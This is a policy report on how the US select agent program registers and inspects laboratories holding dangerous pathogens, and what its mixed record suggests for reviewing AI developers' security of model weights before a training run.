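# US Select Agent Inspections as a Model for Reviewing AI Developers' Security Before a Training Run

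## Dangerous pathogens, AI model weights and inspection in advance

The Federal Select Agent Program is the US government's system for controlling who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run it jointly. A laboratory that wants to work with Ebola virus, for example, has to register, and government inspectors visit the site before it gets its certificate. More than twenty years of these inspections have had mixed results, which bear on whether a government can check, before work starts, that an organization will keep something dangerous secure, in biology or in other fields.

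The same question has come up for companies that build advanced AI. They have to secure their model weights, a set of numbers that a criminal group or foreign intelligence service might copy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for government oversight of the most capable models, suggested making the start of training conditional on "certain safety and security milestones". *AI Model Registries* (2024) listed the select agent database among the precedents for a national register of AI models. The strength of the precedent depends on what the inspections have achieved, and their record is uneven. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found shortcomings on all five of the office's criteria for an overseer, including independence and enforcement.

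### How the program grew

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US government list of those that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The list includes the viruses that cause smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, the bacterium that causes anthrax, the poison ricin, and a bacterium that wilts crops. For threats to human health, the section of the U.S. Code titled *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services to consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is, how it reaches them, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The Secretary of Agriculture applies similar tests for animals and plants. Both departments must review the list at least every two years. The list had 66 entries in March 2017, according to GAO.

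The program began after a microbiologist bought three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, by mail order in 1995. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page, he was guilty of mail and wire fraud because he had misrepresented why he wanted them. But Congress was troubled by how easily a person could obtain such organisms legally. In a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, it directed the health department to list the dangerous agents and set rules for transferring them. CDC then required laboratories that transferred the agents to register. This left a gap, because a laboratory that kept a culture but never transferred it did not have to register.

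Congress tightened the rules on select agents after mailed letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of that year barred certain categories of people from access to the agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended federal control, which had covered transfers, to possession and use, and gave USDA powers to match the health department's. The program's present form dates from 2003.

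When Congress passed the 2002 law, laboratories all over the country already held the listed agents, so it was too late to inspect them before they acquired the agents. Congress gave every holder 90 days to declare what it had, and asked that the first regulations disrupt existing research as little as possible. A comparable scheme for AI would start from the same position, since developers already hold the weights of every model they have trained.

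The next change was Executive Order 13546, which President Obama signed in July 2010 and which cited two problems with the system. The regulations lacked clearly defined security measures scaled to risk. Several departments were also inspecting to different standards, and the cost and inconvenience of complying might drive people out of legitimate research. The order directed the two departments to identify the listed agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Final rules in October 2012 attached extra security requirements to these agents, known as Tier 1. As of March 2017 there were 13, including Ebola virus, smallpox virus and the main anthrax bacterium, but not ricin.

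In December 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program had 276 registered laboratories, 142 of them cleared for Tier 1 agents, according to GAO. A "registered laboratory" is an organization with a certificate, and one registration can cover many rooms and several laboratories. By the end of 2024 the number had fallen by a sixth, to 230, according to the program's annual report. Of these, 119 were registered for Tier 1, still about half. About 8,900 people were approved to handle select agents, roughly 40 for each registered laboratory, and inspectors carried out 196 inspections during the year.

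CDC is the lead agency for 193 of the 230 registered entities, and USDA for the other 37. Universities make up 36% of the entities, and state or local government bodies 29%. Only 17% are commercial companies, whereas nearly all the leading AI developers are companies.

### What an AI developer has to protect

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the developer puts very large amounts of data through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one complete computation of this kind. For a leading model, it uses thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks or months. The run produces the final weights,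 a very long list of numbers that contains nearly everything the developer paid for.

Hardware fails during runs of that length, so engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and restart from the last one after a failure. Early checkpoints are of little use, but a late one may be almost as good as the finished model, so the developer has something worth stealing well before the run is over.

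The research organization RAND (2024) singled out the weights among the parts of an AI system that a thief might want, mainly because training a model costs far more than running one. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief also needs enough computing power to run the model and the design of the network, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent for about 750 words.

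Such a theft also seems very hard to undo. The thief would have an exact copy and could make more, while the original stayed in place. The closest evidence comes from "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall published weights, and that anyone who has them can run them where nobody is monitoring. The safeguards that a developer trains into a model would not hold a thief back for long either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, points out that users can get past them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Theft differs from open release in that a government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so fewer people would have it, but the developer might never find out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two,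 in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A stolen pathogen is somewhat like stolen model weights, since it can be regrown from a trace. But a thief needs physical access to the pathogen and the skill to keep it alive and use it. Weights are in some ways easier to guard. They run to terabytes, so a monitoring system has a chance of catching an unauthorized copy, whereas a vial fits in a pocket. In other ways they are harder to guard. An attacker can reach them from another continent, and a developer that sells access to a model has to keep it running online at all hours, so the weights can't be locked away like a pathogen in a freezer. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), the risk of theft by sophisticated adversaries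 grows as AI becomes more important to national security.

A pre-training security review is an outside check of a developer's security made before a training run starts. (It is not a review of "pretraining", which is AI engineers' term for the first and longest phase of training.) The start of the run is the last moment when the new model's weights do not yet exist in any useful form, much as a laboratory's first inspection comes before the first vial arrives. A reviewer who arrives after the model is finished can still find weaknesses, but cannot know whether someone has already used one to copy a checkpoint. The case for early review is weaker if the developer plans to publish the weights, because after publication there is nothing left to protect from theft. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis for that reason.

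### Accidents, theft and the written plan

Two distinctions run through the select agent record, and it is easy to misread the record without them.

Laboratory safety measures, such as gloves, airflow controls and careful working habits, prevent accidents in which a pathogen infects staff or escapes the building. Security measures, such as locks, background checks and limits on access to information, guard against people who mean harm. The two often support each other, but they can conflict. A sign that names the virus behind a door helps firefighters, but it also helps thieves. In AI, "safety" usually refers instead to how a model behaves. A pre-training security review, as defined here, deals only with theft.

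The US program grew out of security scares. Britain and Canada began overseeing laboratories after accidents, and GAO found that their regulators concentrate on safety. The American rules cover both safety and security, and the law has shifted somewhat toward accidents. In December 2022, Congress added release, theft and loss to a passage of the statute that had mentioned only the risk of terrorism.

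Most of the program's data, however, are about safety. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, meaning that a worker was exposed or an agent escaped its primary containment. Registered laboratories sent 83 of these, and the other 190 came from places such as hospital laboratories, which can unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample. Nobody fell ill. The program also received nine reports of losses, where a laboratory could not account for material, and no reports of theft. As of 2020 it knew of no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003.

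That is a good record, but it is weaker evidence about security than it looks, because theft is usually harder to notice than a leak or a needlestick. Someone who takes a few cells from a culture leaves the vial in place and the inventory unchanged, so a low count of reported thefts could mean that the program prevents theft or that it fails to detect it. The same is true of copied model weights. Accidents still provide some evidence about security, because safety and security depend on the same staff, doors and logbooks, and people who skip one kind of procedure may well skip the other. The anthrax and smallpox lapses of 2014 are therefore relevant to the risk of theft, even though they were failures of safety and record-keeping in which nothing was stolen.

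The other distinction is between a laboratory's written plans and its practice. The regulations require a registered laboratory to develop and implement written security and biological safety plans, train its staff and keep records. An inspector can judge a plan at a desk, but checking whether staff carry it out requires other methods, such as watching them work, comparing the log with the freezer's contents and testing whether the door is locked.

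Even in routine cases, a laboratory's records can differ from what it holds. In one of the nine losses in 2024, the laboratory later recovered the material. The other eight were record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. In two further cases that year, laboratories found select agents that were outside registered space or not listed in the inventory. Cases of this second kind are more worrying because laboratories cannot guard material they do not know they have.

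The gap can also last for years. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories had inadvertently shipped live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. No one became infected, according to GAO, but the shipments had continued for almost as long as the program had existed in its post-2002 form. An AI developer could have the same problem. Its policy may allow only a dozen named engineers to read the weights, while the storage system gives several hundred access because someone loosened the permissions to restart a stalled run.

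## How a laboratory is registered before it may hold a select agent

Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for laboratories that hold agents dangerous to human health. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, gives the text in force in August 2026. USDA has parallel rules for agents that threaten animals and plants. Part 73 has 22 sections, and CDC inspectors concentrate on 13 of them, according to the HHS inspector general's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017).

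A laboratory registering for the first time files an application, puts its staff through background checks, submits written plans and undergoes an inspection. It receives the certificate and acquires the agent only after these steps. At that first inspection, inspectors can examine rooms, equipment and documents, but they cannot watch anyone handle the agent because the laboratory does not have it yet.

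### The application and the Responsible Official

The laboratory applies by filing APHIS/CDC Form 1 through the program's online system. (APHIS is the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, which runs USDA's half of the program.) According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 1* page, the applicant describes its facility and planned work, lists the agents it wants, and names everyone who will have access or potential access to them. It also identifies the buildings and rooms. An applicant that wants only human-health agents sends the form to CDC, and one that wants only animal or plant agents sends it to USDA. If the agents fall under both agencies, the applicant chooses which one to deal with.

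Inspectors can check much of the form by looking around the laboratory. They can confirm that a room exists, that its freezer locks and that it has the containment equipment the work requires. They largely have to trust the laboratory's description of the work, since it concerns what scientists will do after the inspectors leave.

Each applicant also names a Responsible Official, who must ensure that the laboratory follows the rules. Section 73.9 requires this person to know the regulations, have the authority to act for the organization and be physically present at the site. If the laboratory loses its Responsible Official, it must tell CDC or USDA immediately, and it may continue to hold agents only if it appoints an approved replacement. Changes of Responsible Official are fairly common, and in 2024 the program approved 46 across its 230 registered laboratories.

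The Responsible Official must ensure that every room where the laboratory stores or uses agents is inspected at least once a year, and must document the results and the corrections. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Annual Inspection Guidance* says that this internal inspection should cover how staff are carrying out the biosafety and security plans, whether emergency equipment works, and whether everyone with access has had the year's training. In a later review by HHS OIG, 18 of 21 laboratories reported inspecting all the required areas every year from 2013 to 2015. CDC inspectors had already cited nearly all of the laboratories that reported falling short. A careless internal inspection is much harder to spot than a missing one, because it produces the same paperwork as a thorough inspection instead of leaving a gap in the file.

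### Checks on the people

Nobody may have access to a select agent without approval from CDC or USDA, and that approval depends on a security risk assessment by the FBI. Under Section 73.10, access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent as well as actual possession, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it. An equivalent rule for model weights would cover a systems administrator who could grant themselves permission to read the files, even if they never read them.

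The assessment is an electronic records check in which FBI staff look for facts that disqualify a person under federal law. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, the program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people as "restricted persons". Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and three were unlawful users of controlled substances. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

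The government may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of certain terrorist links or of being an agent of a foreign power. This provision bears most directly on theft by a state, but a recruit with a clean record whom no agency suspects would pass. Approval lasts up to three years. If the laboratory ends someone's access, it must immediately report that and the reason.

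The FBI also checks the organization and any individual who owns or controls it. For a company, this means anyone with at least half of the ownership or voting stock, and any manager or executive with authority over the agents or the people who use them. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from this part of the check. Government bodies alone make up 42% of registered laboratories, so the program has applied its ownership test to only some laboratories. Most AI developers would face such a test, but it would not cover an investor with a 30% stake and no management role.

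Once a laboratory is operating, inspectors can check much of this from its records. It must keep a current list of approved people and a log of the name, date and time for every entry into areas containing agents, and inspectors can compare the two. This comparison won't reveal an unapproved person who used someone else's keycard, because the log shows the approved cardholder's name no matter who entered. Part 73 requires laboratories to forbid keycard sharing, but an inspector visiting for three days will rarely catch anyone doing it.

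For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also make its own assessment of each person's suitability. Its security plan must describe how it does this before giving someone access and how it continues to do so afterwards. Staff must report incidents or conditions, in themselves or in their colleagues, that could affect someone's ability to work safely or to protect the agent. They also attend a yearly briefing on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior by insiders. Section 73.11 does not list what should disqualify a person, so the laboratory decides. Inspectors may ask for records of the suitability program and can confirm that the briefings took place, but they have little way of telling whether a scientist would report a friend who had begun to behave strangely.

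The checks go one step further for smallpox virus. Anyone with unescorted access to it must hold a Top Secret security clearance.

### The three written plans

The applicant submits plans for security, biosafety and incident response, so inspectors can read them before visiting. The laboratory must review each plan and test it with a drill or exercise at least once a year. It must record how the drill or exercise tested the plan, who took part, what problems came up and what it did about them.

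The security plan must be based on an assessment of the risks at that site, and the protection must be proportionate to the danger of the agent. Among other things, the plan covers inventory control, lost keys and passwords, changes of lock or permission when staff leave, cleaning and repairs, suspicious visitors and unexpected shipments. Part 73 requires some specific measures. For instance, freezers that hold agents must be secured, and an approved person must continuously escort any cleaner or repair worker who could otherwise reach an agent. A laboratory may use different measures if they are at least as secure, and the inspector must then decide whether they are.

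Tier 1 laboratories have to meet more specific physical requirements:

- At least three barriers must stand between an intruder and the agent, each adding to the delay. The laboratory must monitor one of them for attempts to get around it.
- An intrusion detection system must cover the registered rooms, and areas giving access to them, whenever nobody is there.
- Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm. Otherwise the barriers must hold an intruder until they do.

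A laboratory that holds smallpox virus must have four barriers instead of three, including a perimeter fence, and a guard force on site at all times. An inspector can check the barriers directly, but the laboratory itself determines the response time. An inspector who wants better evidence of that time than a letter from the local police has to look for a drill in which someone timed the response.

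The provisions on information security are the nearest thing in Part 73 to rules for protecting model weights. Under the laboratory's security plan, any outside connection to the systems that manage security for the registered rooms must be isolated or open only to authenticated users. Users may have access only to the files and equipment their role requires, and that access must change when their role does. The plan must also provide for regular patching, protection against malicious software, and backup security measures for when the access controls or cameras fail. These measures protect the computers used to secure the agent and store its records. An attacker who got past them would still have to enter the building to take the agent, but one who got past similar controls at an AI developer might already be able to copy the weights.

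Section 73.11 does not require a penetration test, which is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The yearly drill comes closest, but the laboratory organizes and documents it itself.

In the biosafety plan, the laboratory describes the hazards of each agent and the equipment and working practices that contain it. It also explains how it disinfects and how it avoids contamination when staff handle select agents and other organisms in the same room. Under the rule, laboratories "should consider" the manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on genetic engineering when they write the plan. CDC inspectors use both to identify possible noncompliance, so these documents carry more weight than the wording suggests.

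The incident response plan covers theft, loss, release, inventory discrepancies, breaches of information systems, bomb threats, fires, power failures and severe weather. It must name the people in charge and describe how the laboratory will coordinate with local emergency services. An inspector can check that the phone numbers are current and that the emergency equipment is in place. Records of past drills are some evidence of how staff might perform in a real incident, although staff usually know when they are in a drill.

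### What inspectors do on site

Section 73.18 allows, but does not require, the government to inspect a laboratory before issuing a certificate. In practice, the program inspects on site before issuing or renewing a certificate, as GAO described in 2017. Anyone drafting a similar scheme would have to decide whether to require the inspection or leave it to the agency's discretion, as Part 73 does.

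A laboratory usually has plenty of time to prepare for an announced inspection. According to a Federal Select Agent Program presentation, program staff contact the Responsible Official up to six months ahead to propose dates. One or two months ahead, the lead inspector begins discussing which documents the team will review and whom it might interview. The laboratory then uploads its files and arranges escorts for the inspectors.

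A laboratory can also see the inspectors' questions in advance. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* page has more than 30 checklists, which inspectors use. They are based on the regulations and on national standards, including the biosafety manual and the NIH guidelines. Some cover subjects such as security, training or records, while others apply to one level of containment or to a single disease, such as avian influenza. The program encourages laboratories to use the checklists for internal inspections. This probably helps compliance, because a laboratory can find and fix faults before inspectors arrive. It also means that an announced inspection partly tests how well the laboratory has prepared for it.

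The size of the inspection depends on the laboratory. GAO reported that a simple inspection might take one or two inspectors one day, while a large and complex one could take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks. CDC's archived page *Select Agents and Toxins* gives about three days as typical. Team members divide up tasks such as going through records and drafting the report. They read the plans, inventory and training files, walk through the laboratory and interview its staff. At the end they brief management on their observations, the program's term for possible noncompliance, and a written report follows.

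Inspections continue for as long as the registration lasts. HHS OIG distinguished eight types and counted how many of each CDC carried out from 2013 to 2015:

| Type of inspection | What inspectors examine | Notice to the laboratory | Number, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entity | Rooms and documents of a new applicant | Announced | 10 |
| Registration renewal | The laboratory's entire select agent program, ideally every three years | Announced or unannounced | 273 |
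| New space | Rooms added to an existing registration | Announced | 26 |
| Maximum containment | Laboratories at the highest level of containment, every year | Announced | 20 |
| Verification | Whether the laboratory has resolved earlier observations | Announced or unannounced | 130 |
| Compliance | A specific problem, such as a reported loss or release | Announced or unannounced | 25 |
| Reinspection | Whether the laboratory has fixed an unresolved compliance problem | Announced or unannounced | 14 |
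| Investigation | A complaint of severe noncompliance | Announced or unannounced | 2 |

Only ten of these 500 inspections were of new applicants. The advance checks the program is known for are therefore a small share of its work, and most of what it has learned comes from reinspecting laboratories that were already operating.

The program now sorts its inspections into six types and no longer lists investigations and reinspections separately. An "amendment assessment" covers new rooms and any other change that needs a visit before approval.

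Inspectors may enter any registered site without notice and copy its records. GAO reported that the program decided in February 2017 to make all verification inspections unannounced. The more recent presentation says only that on-site verifications "may be unannounced", and that renewals are announced. Even for an unannounced inspection, the lead inspector contacts the Responsible Official either the day before or the same day. A day is enough time to tidy a bench or update a log, but probably not to install a missing barrier or train forty people, so the surprise still has some value.

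CDC decides how often its inspectors return using a complexity score, which reflects the laboratory's size, the danger of its agents, whether it works with animals or grows agents on a large scale, and its compliance, among other things. A laboratory that scores 100 or more can expect a visit every year between renewals, and one that scores below 100 can expect a single visit. If a laboratory only stores agents, or is registered without holding any, CDC is likely to do the check between renewals remotely. A remote inspector can review documents well but sees only what the laboratory chooses to upload or show on camera. USDA inspects its laboratories every year.

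Senior officials on the USDA side of the program told GAO that it is much easier to establish that a laboratory meets the security requirements than that it is carrying out its biosafety plan. An inspector can check that a door has a lock, but will find it harder to measure whether staff follow procedures safely.

The officials were comparing security with safety, but some security measures are as hard to check as safe handling because they depend on habits, such as escorting visitors at all times and keeping passwords private. Some safety features, such as ventilation systems, are as easy to inspect as locks. Focusing on security would therefore not be enough to make a review of AI developers easy. Many controls on model weights are software settings, which an engineer can change a minute after an inspector reads them.

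Some of the experts GAO consulted thought that the program had put too little emphasis on verifying that certain laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and some linked this to the accidental releases of 2014 and 2015. The program replied that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures. Since 2017, Part 73 has required laboratories to keep their test data for inactivation, which means treating a pathogen so that it can no longer grow or infect but material from it can still be studied. The lead scientist must also sign a certificate for the treated material. Inspectors can now read the data and the certificate, but they still rely on the laboratory to have done the tests properly.

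Many of the experts and laboratory representatives also said that inspectors spent too long checking inventories, in part by counting vials. The experts thought this did little to prevent theft, since a thief could take some of a vial's contents and leave the vial. Some laboratories complained of time-consuming reviews of records to check that a "Rob" in one document matched a "Robert" in another.

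An accurate inventory is evidence that staff keep up their records, and counting can turn up forgotten material. But counting does little to prevent theft for the hours it takes, and an AI reviewer who spent the visit confirming that each checkpoint file was still in its folder would be making the same mistake.

### The certificate and changes to it

If the laboratory meets the requirements, it receives a certificate that is valid for at most three years. The certificate covers one physical location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings, and applies only to the agents and activities it names. The laboratory must then comply with the rules for every agent on its registration, whether or not it has the agent. For example, a laboratory that registers for Ebola virus as a precaution must meet the full Tier 1 requirements before it receives any of the virus.

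A registered laboratory still needs CDC or USDA to authorize each transfer in advance under section 73.16, and the sender and recipient usually both need registrations that cover the agent. The authorization expires after 30 days, or immediately if the facts supporting it change. The recipient must report the agent's arrival within two business days, and must report a package as late once it is more than 48 hours overdue. In 2024 the program approved 231 transfers.

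A laboratory needs written approval before it changes the rooms, agents, activities or personnel on its registration. The Responsible Official submits the relevant pages of Form 1, and the agency may ask for more documents or send inspectors. The online system automatically handles simple updates, such as removing a person. Adding a person takes longer because the FBI check has to come first.

In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments that its staff had to review, or about four for every registered laboratory. Laboratories modified 551 descriptions of their research, added 126 and removed 117, and these changes made up 83% of the total. Another 47 amendments changed a room or suite.

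The program's presentation lists only 11 amendment assessments in 2023, so unless 2024 was very different, staff approved almost all of these changes from documents, without a visit. That seems reasonable when a laboratory wants to reword a research aim. But after a year or two, a laboratory may be doing work that no inspector considered when the program issued the certificate, and the program would know of the change mainly from the laboratory's own account. AI developers also revise their plans often, so a reviewer would have to decide in advance which changes justify another visit.

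### Experiments that need separate approval

Some experiments are too dangerous for the ordinary certificate to cover. Section 73.13 lists three kinds:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and if the resistance could compromise control of the disease;
- making artificial DNA that carries the genes for an extremely lethal toxin, which in practice means botulinum toxin;
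- combining the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak with the one that causes COVID-19, in ways that transfer the genes that make them dangerous.

A laboratory must send a written request with supporting scientific information, and it needs approval even to possess the products of such an experiment. The government can attach conditions to its approval, and it can withdraw the approval or the laboratory's whole registration if the laboratory breaks the rules. The program received two requests in 2024, both for versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both.

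Two requests in a year among 230 laboratories could mean that few scientists want to do this work, or that some do not realize their experiment is on the list. Inspectors have no direct way to tell which. They can ask for laboratory notebooks and the minutes of the committee that reviews risky research at each institution, which the laboratory must produce under Part 73. If nobody recorded that an experiment was of a listed kind, the inspectors would probably miss it.

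The federal government also controls some research through its funding. In the summer of 2026 it introduced a policy on federally funded work with dangerous pathogens. Scientists gave it mixed reviews, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Even some who favor tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government would support. The select agent rules avoid that problem because they name the agents and describe the experiments. But because the list is short and specific, it leaves out any new kind of dangerous experiment until someone amends the rule.

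### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The list of agents has changed more than the procedure. In January 2024 the two departments proposed several changes to the list and four new regulatory requirements (Federal Select Agent Program, *HHS/USDA Notices of Proposed Rulemaking*). CDC's final rule for human-health agents, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, published that December, updated the list and left the other proposals for a separate rule. As of August 2026, the sections of Part 73 on registration, personnel checks, written plans and records had not been amended since January 2017.

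The new list took effect on January 16, 2025. It no longer includes three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a livestock disease people can also catch. These had been the three agents most often registered with CDC, and a laboratory that held no other select agents or toxins no longer needs a certificate. Nipah virus, which can cause fatal inflammation of the brain, moved up to Tier 1, so laboratories that work with it now need suitability assessments and three security barriers. The current list has 63 agents and toxins, according to a Federal Select Agent Program fact sheet.

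The offices that run the program have changed names but kept their roles since GAO and HHS OIG wrote about them in 2017. CDC's Division of Select Agents and Toxins became the Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance before 2025. It also manages permits for importing infectious material, according to a CDC fact sheet (2026). The USDA office is now the Division of Agricultural Select Agents and Toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program reported that both offices worked at reduced capacity from October 1 to November 12, 2025, when their departments' funding lapsed.

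CDC has also proposed a new form, Form 6, for reporting select agents that a laboratory finds by accident, such as in a vial at the back of an old freezer. The program's five existing forms cover registration, transfers, incidents, agents identified in samples and exemptions, and none of them is designed for accidental finds. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* says that Form 6 should lead to more consistent assessment of possible violations.

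## What inspectors find and what happens next

Between 2013 and 2015, CDC inspectors found possible breaches of the rules at every laboratory they inspected. They carried out 500 inspections of 275 registered laboratories and recorded 8,111 observations, according to the 2017 study by HHS OIG. The median laboratory had 22 observations over the three years, usually from two inspections. Totals ranged from 2 to 161.

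These totals are a poor measure of danger. A name missing from a contact list counts as one observation, the same as an unapproved person having access to a freezer. A university with dozens of registered rooms has more chances to make mistakes than a company with one. HHS OIG relied on the program's own data and did not check whether they were accurate or complete. The breakdown by rule is more useful because it gives some idea of where inspectors look and what they can detect.

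### What the observations were about

Biosafety and security together made up 61% of the observations, split almost evenly. Incident response and record-keeping came next with 13% each, followed by training with 7%.

Nearly three-quarters of the biosafety observations were departures from the biosafety manual or the NIH guidelines, which Part 73 only requires laboratories to consider. The regulation itself requires containment to be "sufficient", which alone gives an inspector little to check. The manual and guidelines are detailed enough for an inspector to check a laboratory against them. A rule requiring AI developers to keep their weights secure would need a technical standard for the same reason.

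The security observations relate more directly to theft, and HHS OIG sorted all 2,369 of them by paragraph of the rule. The largest group, 268, concerned procedures for reporting suspected crimes to the Responsible Official and the authorities. The second largest, 198, concerned shipping and receiving. The third, 164, concerned the requirement to limit computer users to the files and equipment they need for their roles.

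The five paragraphs on information systems account for 549 observations, nearly a quarter of the security total and more than one per inspection on average. They include 119 on patching and updates and 95 on protection against malicious software. The government had revised the regulations in October 2012, so some laboratories may still have been adjusting to the changes. An AI company should be better at this than a biology department, but these are ordinary lapses that happen wherever people are busy with other work.

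About 59% of the security observations fall under the paragraph that lists what the written plan must contain, and only 5% under the paragraph that lists day-to-day requirements such as locking freezers. In 500 inspections, CDC inspectors cited the rule against sharing keycards and passwords 18 times, and the rule on escorting cleaners and repair workers six times.

Inspectors may cite plans more often than breaches of the daily rules because it is easier to find fault with a document than to catch someone lending a colleague a keycard. That seems more likely than laboratories following the daily rules much better than they write plans. The division isn't exact, since an inspector who finds an unpatched computer would also cite the paragraph on the plan. Still, someone who read only the totals could easily mistake a record of poor paperwork for a record of poor security, or the reverse.

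New applicants did worst, with a median of 33 observations per inspection, compared with 13 for announced renewals. CDC announced all ten of their first inspections, which produced 325 observations in total. This is probably the best evidence in the record for inspecting in advance, because inspectors found the faults before the laboratories had any select agents that could be stolen or spilled. But ten is a small sample, and established laboratories had already corrected the faults earlier inspectors found. Inspectors may also have been able to find some of the new applicants' faults without a visit, by reading their plans.

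### Announced and unannounced visits

CDC aimed to make about 30% of its inspections unannounced. It reached 9% in both 2013 and 2014, and 40% in 2015. Officials told HHS OIG that they had announced more visits in the first two years to teach laboratories about the 2012 rules, since more staff are present when they know inspectors are coming.

| Type of inspection | Announced: number | Announced: median observations | Unannounced: number | Unannounced: median observations |
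|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration renewal | 262 | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| Verification of earlier corrections | 66 | 14 | 64 | 9 |
| Compliance (a specific problem) | 5 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| All types | 405 | 13 | 95 | 10 |

Among renewal inspections, unannounced visits found considerably more than announced ones. Renewals are the fairest comparison because they always cover the laboratory's whole select agent program. The bottom row, where unannounced visits found less, combines different kinds of inspection. Of the 95 unannounced visits, 84 were for verification or compliance, which tend to be narrower than a renewal.

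But only 11 renewals were unannounced, and CDC had no formal policy for choosing them. If inspectors surprised the laboratories they already had doubts about, they would have found more problems there with or without the surprise. The way visits were chosen may also explain why announced verification visits produced more observations than unannounced ones. Inspectors might have given notice to the laboratories with the most corrections to check, so that the right people and files would be ready. An announced visit can also produce more observations because inspectors spend less time waiting for staff to find records.

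The figures therefore can't show whether surprise makes inspectors more effective, but they do show that surprise visits are feasible and that inspectors still find plenty of problems on them. Median counts also don't capture what may be the main benefit of surprise, catching problems that staff would fix before an announced visit, such as a door propped open. HHS OIG suggested that CDC study the question. The cleanest test would be to choose by lot which laboratories due for renewal get a surprise inspection, but the program now announces its renewal inspections and so no longer collects the data for that comparison. A new inspection scheme could draw lots from its first year at little cost.

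### When laboratories inspect themselves

HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) compared 20 laboratories' yearly self-inspections with CDC's inspections. For each laboratory, it took the 2015 CDC renewal inspection and the self-inspection closest to it in time, and checked both against the ten regulatory headings that CDC officials said a self-inspection should cover. On average, the laboratories had found problems under about one heading and CDC inspectors under five. HHS OIG found no case in which a laboratory had identified a problem under a heading where CDC inspectors found none.

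Only six of the 20 laboratories reported finding any security problem in three years of self-inspections, but CDC inspectors found at least one at 18 of them during the 2015 renewal visits alone.

Part of the difference comes from the design of the study. HHS OIG chose the laboratories to cover a range of sizes, types and compliance histories, so the averages don't apply to the whole program. It counted headings, so a laboratory with one trivial lapse under a heading scored the same as one with ten serious lapses. Six of the laboratories inspected themselves after the CDC visit, almost seven months later on average, and may already have fixed what the CDC inspectors found.

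The other 14 laboratories had inspected themselves first, on average a little over three months before CDC inspectors arrived. New problems can appear in three months, but probably not under four headings. At five of the 14, CDC inspectors found problems under headings that the laboratory's own inspection paperwork didn't mention.

None of the laboratories' documents covered all ten headings. They covered five on average, and two laboratories covered only two. Confusion caused some of the omissions, because the program's guidance at the time did not clearly state which headings to include. CDC agreed to clarify the requirement and improve training. But 15 of the 24 CDC inspectors that HHS OIG surveyed thought that self-inspections were not always thorough enough. Some said that laboratories treated them as an administrative burden, and others said that people are unwilling to report bad news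 about themselves.

CDC inspectors were not entirely consistent either. Ten of the 24 said that inspectors applied the rule on self-inspection inconsistently, and 11 of the 21 laboratories in the survey agreed. One Responsible Official complained of being cited for things that other inspectors had accepted. GAO reported similar problems in 2017. Internal reviews by CDC and USDA had found that inspectors' knowledge of the regulations varied, and several laboratories said that inspectors had treated their own ideas of best practice as requirements. Some of the spread between two observations and 161 may therefore reflect which inspectors a laboratory got.

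### What the inspectors missed

We cannot tell from the number of observations how many problems inspectors missed. To learn that, someone has to check the same laboratories again. The nearest thing to such a check on CDC inspectors is a July 2011 report by the HHS inspector general, which a congressional committee released in 2014. According to the Reuters article *U.S. CDC lab inspectors may have risked public safety* (Morgan, 2014), the inspector general concluded that CDC inspectors "did not effectively monitor and enforce" some of the regulations at the laboratories concerned. In many cases, dangerous pathogens had ended up with people who were not approved to handle them.

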